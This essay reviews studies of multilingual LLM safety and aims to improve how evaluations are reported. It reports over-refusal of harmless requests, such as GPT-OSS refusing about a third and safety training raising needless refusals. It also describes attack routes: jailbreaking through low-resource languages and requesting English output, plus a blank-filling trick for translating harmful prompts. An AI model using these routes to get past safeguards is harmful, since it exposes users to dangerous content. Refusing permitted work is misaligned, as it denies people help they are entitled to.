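Such a reason can exist. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave the MultiJail prompts in ten languages to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They modelled the probability of a safe reply as

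P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ the general difficulty of the language, and τ the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

When the researchers predicted replies in a language they had left out, safe replies got a higher predicted probability than unsafe ones 87.5% of the time. Results from other languages therefore help predict which prompts and models will fail in a new one. They don't show how often failures will occur, because that depends on γ and δ, which researchers can't estimate without data from the new language.

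The premise about which languages researchers use is well supported. In the survey by Yong and colleagues, safety papers that covered only English outnumbered all the others every year from 2020 to 2024.

### Results that don't carry over

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach bypassed a widely used model's safeguards with under 1% of unsafe prompts in English and 79% in low-resource languages, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Results for newer models are more mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies and how often they refused similarly worded harmless requests.

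| Model | Harmful replies, original English | Harmful replies, translated | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo is the clearest example of English results overstating safety in other languages. It had no failures in 200 English requests, so the 95% upper limit on its English failure rate is about 1.5%, but it failed on 13.7% of the translated requests. Llama was safer after translation. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS were safe in nearly every case, but GPT-OSS refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Some of those refusals were probably right, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.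 The translated prompts also contain new details, which may explain part of the differences.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal. Of their 61 model configurations, 22 were least safe in English. Grok gave harmful replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and failure to understand the prompt explained very little of the difference. But the 61 configurations are only 16 models run at different randomness settings, and 16 of the 22 that were least safe in English are versions of Grok, so the count makes the pattern look more widespread than it is.

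The drop is steepest in small open models and in languages with very little text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. *AfriGuard* (2026) also reports low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions.

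A model's safety in the tested languages doesn't reliably predict its safety in others, where it may be more or less safe. Reporting a pass without saying which languages were tested always overstates the test's coverage, but it overstates safety only for some models and languages.

### Safety training in English can transfer

Testing in English might be enough if training a model to be safe in English also made it safe in other languages. There is good evidence that some training does transfer. Li, Yong and Bach (*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, 2024) trained models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, all in English. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred text in each pair more likely. Then they gave the models about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled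 25 continuations per prompt.

Averaged over the languages, the share of prompts for which mGPT 1.3B produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% before training to 3.9% afterwards. It fell from 45.6% to 6.3% for a small BLOOM model and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

Li and colleagues also found a likely reason. In mGPT, 36 of 196,608 neurons promoted toxic words, often in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down by hand cut average toxicity in all 17 languages, from 0.175 to 0.032 overall. However, training helped least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text of the 17 in mGPT's training data. The study included no low-resource languages because the tool that scored toxicity didn't support them. Avoiding abusive text is also a different task from refusing a request for dangerous instructions.

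Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusals directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled, and used DPO to train them to refuse again. The table gives the share of harmful replies, first in six better-resourced European languages, including English, and then in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

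| Training data | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% / 59.0% | 67.2% / 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% / 3.3% | 1.2% / 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 17,334 | 2.6% / 3.9% | 0.6% / 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% / 6.0% | 0.2% / 0.8% |

English examples alone removed most of the harmful replies in every language. For the larger model, however, 9.1% remained in the less-resourced group, and 19.8% in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough. But the set with all twelve languages was also twelve times as large, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples.

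Training the 8B model on one language at a time gives a fairer comparison. After training on English examples, 6.2% of its Latvian replies were harmful, slightly fewer than after training on Latvian examples (8.1%). The model trained on Latvian examples still gave harmful replies in English 35.0% of the time. English training transferred well to Latvian, but it also made the model much more likely to answer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian requests in the wrong language. The models may also have kept traces of their original safety training, which would make refusals easier to restore.

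Other studies disagree about how well safety training transfers between languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that training in 44 languages helped other languages almost as much as the 44. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that training on high-resource languages alone consistently did worse than adding data in the target languages. A developer may not need safety examples in every language, but transfer varies with the model and the language, and the developer can only find out how much occurs by testing.

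### Larger models

Larger models often have smaller safety gaps between languages. In the less-resourced European languages, the standard Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 18.5% of requests and the 70B version to 4.4%. In the better-resourced languages, the rates were 2.0% and 1.6%.

A larger model is not necessarily safer across languages. The two Apertus models were equally safe in English, but the larger one was less safe after translation. The gap between languages also persists in some of the strongest models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models with prompts grounded in particular countries. Attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 43.6% to 48.3% of the time in French, German, Japanese and Spanish, all high-resource languages. The prompts differed by country, so some of this gap may come from their content.

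The largest gaps in this section come from small open models, and a current assistant may do much better. Qwen3.5's results show that a model can be almost equally safe in 60 languages, but we can't infer from them which other models are.

### From capability gaps to safety gaps

Winograd and paraphrase scores exist for some languages that have no safety tests, so an evaluator might treat a low score as a warning. The inference requires four things to be true:

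- The low score reflects weak understanding of the language, not a faulty test.
- The weakness extends to harmful requests.
- A model that understands a request less well is less likely to refuse it.
- The model still understands enough to give a harmful answer.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together, because the model must understand too little to detect the harm but enough to help with it.

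*XL-SafetyBench* compared capability with safety, though it used exam questions rather than Winograd schemas. Across 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation between exam accuracy and successful attacks was −0.47, so more capable combinations tended to be safer. Subtracting each model's and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03. A model that did better in a language than these averages predicted was therefore no safer in that language.

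This doesn't refute the inference, because subtracting the language averages also removes any general tendency for weaker languages to be less safe. Still, the averages don't fit that tendency well. The models scored higher on the exam in Spanish (87.7%) than in French (86.0%), but attacks succeeded more often in Spanish.

Li and colleagues have evidence closer to a paraphrase test. They measured how well mGPT's internal states matched sentences in other languages with their English translations. Safety training in English reduced toxicity more in languages with a better match (a correlation of 0.73). The ability to match sentences with the same meaning may therefore help safety training transfer between languages. But the match only predicts how much training reduces toxicity, so it doesn't show how safe the model is afterward.

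The link between understanding and refusal is the weakest. Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness score from the models' hidden states, using a direction learned from ten high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, the score usually still separated harmful from harmless requests, but it was lower for both kinds. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 4. If harmless requests score 1 and harmful ones 5 in English, but −1 and 3 in Swahili, the gap is the same in both languages, but the model refuses harmful requests only in English. In many cases, artificially raising the score made the models refuse, which suggests that their hidden states had already encoded the harm without triggering a refusal.

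Oppong and colleagues found that almost nothing of the English refusal direction remains in four African languages. They measured the distance between the average harmful and average harmless prompt along an English direction, while Aziz and colleagues measured whether individual prompts could still be sorted. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

How well a model recognises harm also depends on which harmless prompts are used for comparison. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. The figures below are the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one in Qwen2.5 7B, where chance is 0.5.

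| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the model could recognise a dangerous topic but could barely tell a harmful request from a harmless one on that topic. Poor understanding therefore probably contributes to some safety failures.

A low capability score in a language is a good reason to test safety in it, but it can't replace the test. A high score is even less useful as evidence of safety, since Grok was least safe in English and Mistral helped with a harmful request in fluent Swahili.

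### Weak ability and rare use

A model that writes a language badly may be unable to do much harm in it. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that replies in low-resource languages were more often harmful but less often relevant to the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) offers some further support. It tested English requests on models that could read web pages in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili and were told which language to answer in. In four closed models, the share of harmful answers was 50.3% when they answered in English and 57.4% when they answered in the language of the page. The increase was mostly in Chinese and Hindi, which have more resources than Igbo and Swahili.

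The objection is reasonable for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and an unusable reply adds nothing. But an attacker can write in a weak language and ask for the answer in English. Some harms, such as encouraging someone to hurt themselves, also require little skill. And the protection disappears as the model improves, so a developer would have to repeat the test with each version.

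Another objection is that most people use assistants in languages that developers do test, so a model could be safe in most conversations despite its gaps. Suppose 95% of harmful requests are in tested languages, where 1% succeed, and 5% are in other languages, where 10% succeed. The overall rate is 1.45%, but about a third of the harmful replies are in the other languages. The low average is accurate, but speakers of those languages can learn little from it about their own risk. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also cites a 2024 finding that low-resource languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content even without adversarial intent.

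### Translating before screening

A developer could translate every request into English and screen the translation with a classifier, a program that flags harmful text. One well-tested English classifier could then serve many languages. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), translation followed by a fixed classifier detected toxic text better than ready-made classifiers did in 12 of 16 languages. This approach is reasonable where nobody has trained a classifier for the language.

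The approach works less well where the translation is poor. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can add toxic content or hide it, and that errors are especially likely with dialects and mixed languages. Among the MultiJail prompts, Zhang and colleagues found a translation that had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". If a screening system made the same mistake, its classifier would receive a harmless question, while the model might still interpret the original correctly.

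Developers can instead train the classifier on translated examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained this way, using harmful prompts translated together with similar harmless ones. Its developers told the translation system which script and level of formality to use. They held back 10% to 70% of the data for testing, with the largest shares for the lowest-resource languages.

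Either method may make the product safer than the model alone. The safety claim then also depends on the translator or classifier, and the developer still has to test the whole system in each language. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing the model and the product separately, to find out which one failed.

### Improving safety in under-served languages

Language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which makes safety data hard to produce. Neuwinger and colleagues got around this by replacing the harmful phrases with labelled blanks, translating the rest, and filling the blanks in the target language. They also filled the blanks with harmless phrases to create matching prompts that a model should answer. In some of the harmful prompts, they inserted local groups, institutions and events. These versions were usually no more effective as attacks than the plain translations,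 but they exposed some failures that the plain translations did not.

Training on this data reduced Olmo 3 7B's harmful replies from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, and its score on a maths test fell from 83.0% to 76.2%. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful replies fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, and its maths score fell by over 15 points. Its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.5% to 5.3% on the same set of prompts, but from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate test of needless refusals.

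*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) proposes a smaller intervention, training selected neurons on translations of 802 English attack prompts and safe replies. Aziz and colleagues avoid retraining. Their method uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to decide when to strengthen the model's internal harmfulness signal. In six low-resource languages, it raised the refusal rate from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless requests. The method requires access to the model's internals.

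### Wording a claim to match the test

Evaluators can avoid overstating coverage by naming the languages they tested and giving a result for each. Yong and colleagues recommend also reporting the score for the worst language, because it may not be apparent from the average. In earlier results that they reanalysed, the open model Vicuna had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 over ten languages but only 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower minimum (62.6 against 70.1).

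The claim should also include the model version, since later training can change a model's safety even when the new data are harmless. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on harmless data in other languages could alter how a model responded to attacks in English. The type of prompt, the method of judging and the refusal rate for harmless requests also matter.

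Instead of "The model refuses harmful requests", an evaluator could write:

"Version 2.1 refused 97% of 500 direct harmful requests in English, 95% in French and 84% in Swahili. It also refused 2%, 3% and 6% of 500 similar harmless requests in those languages. The prompts were translations from English, and native speakers judged the replies. We did not test other languages or attempts to get around the refusals."

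An evaluator who has grounds for extending the result to an untested language can include them in the claim: "We have not tested Portuguese, but we expect a refusal rate of 90% to 97%, because the same method predicted the rates in Spanish, Italian and Romanian to within three percentage points."
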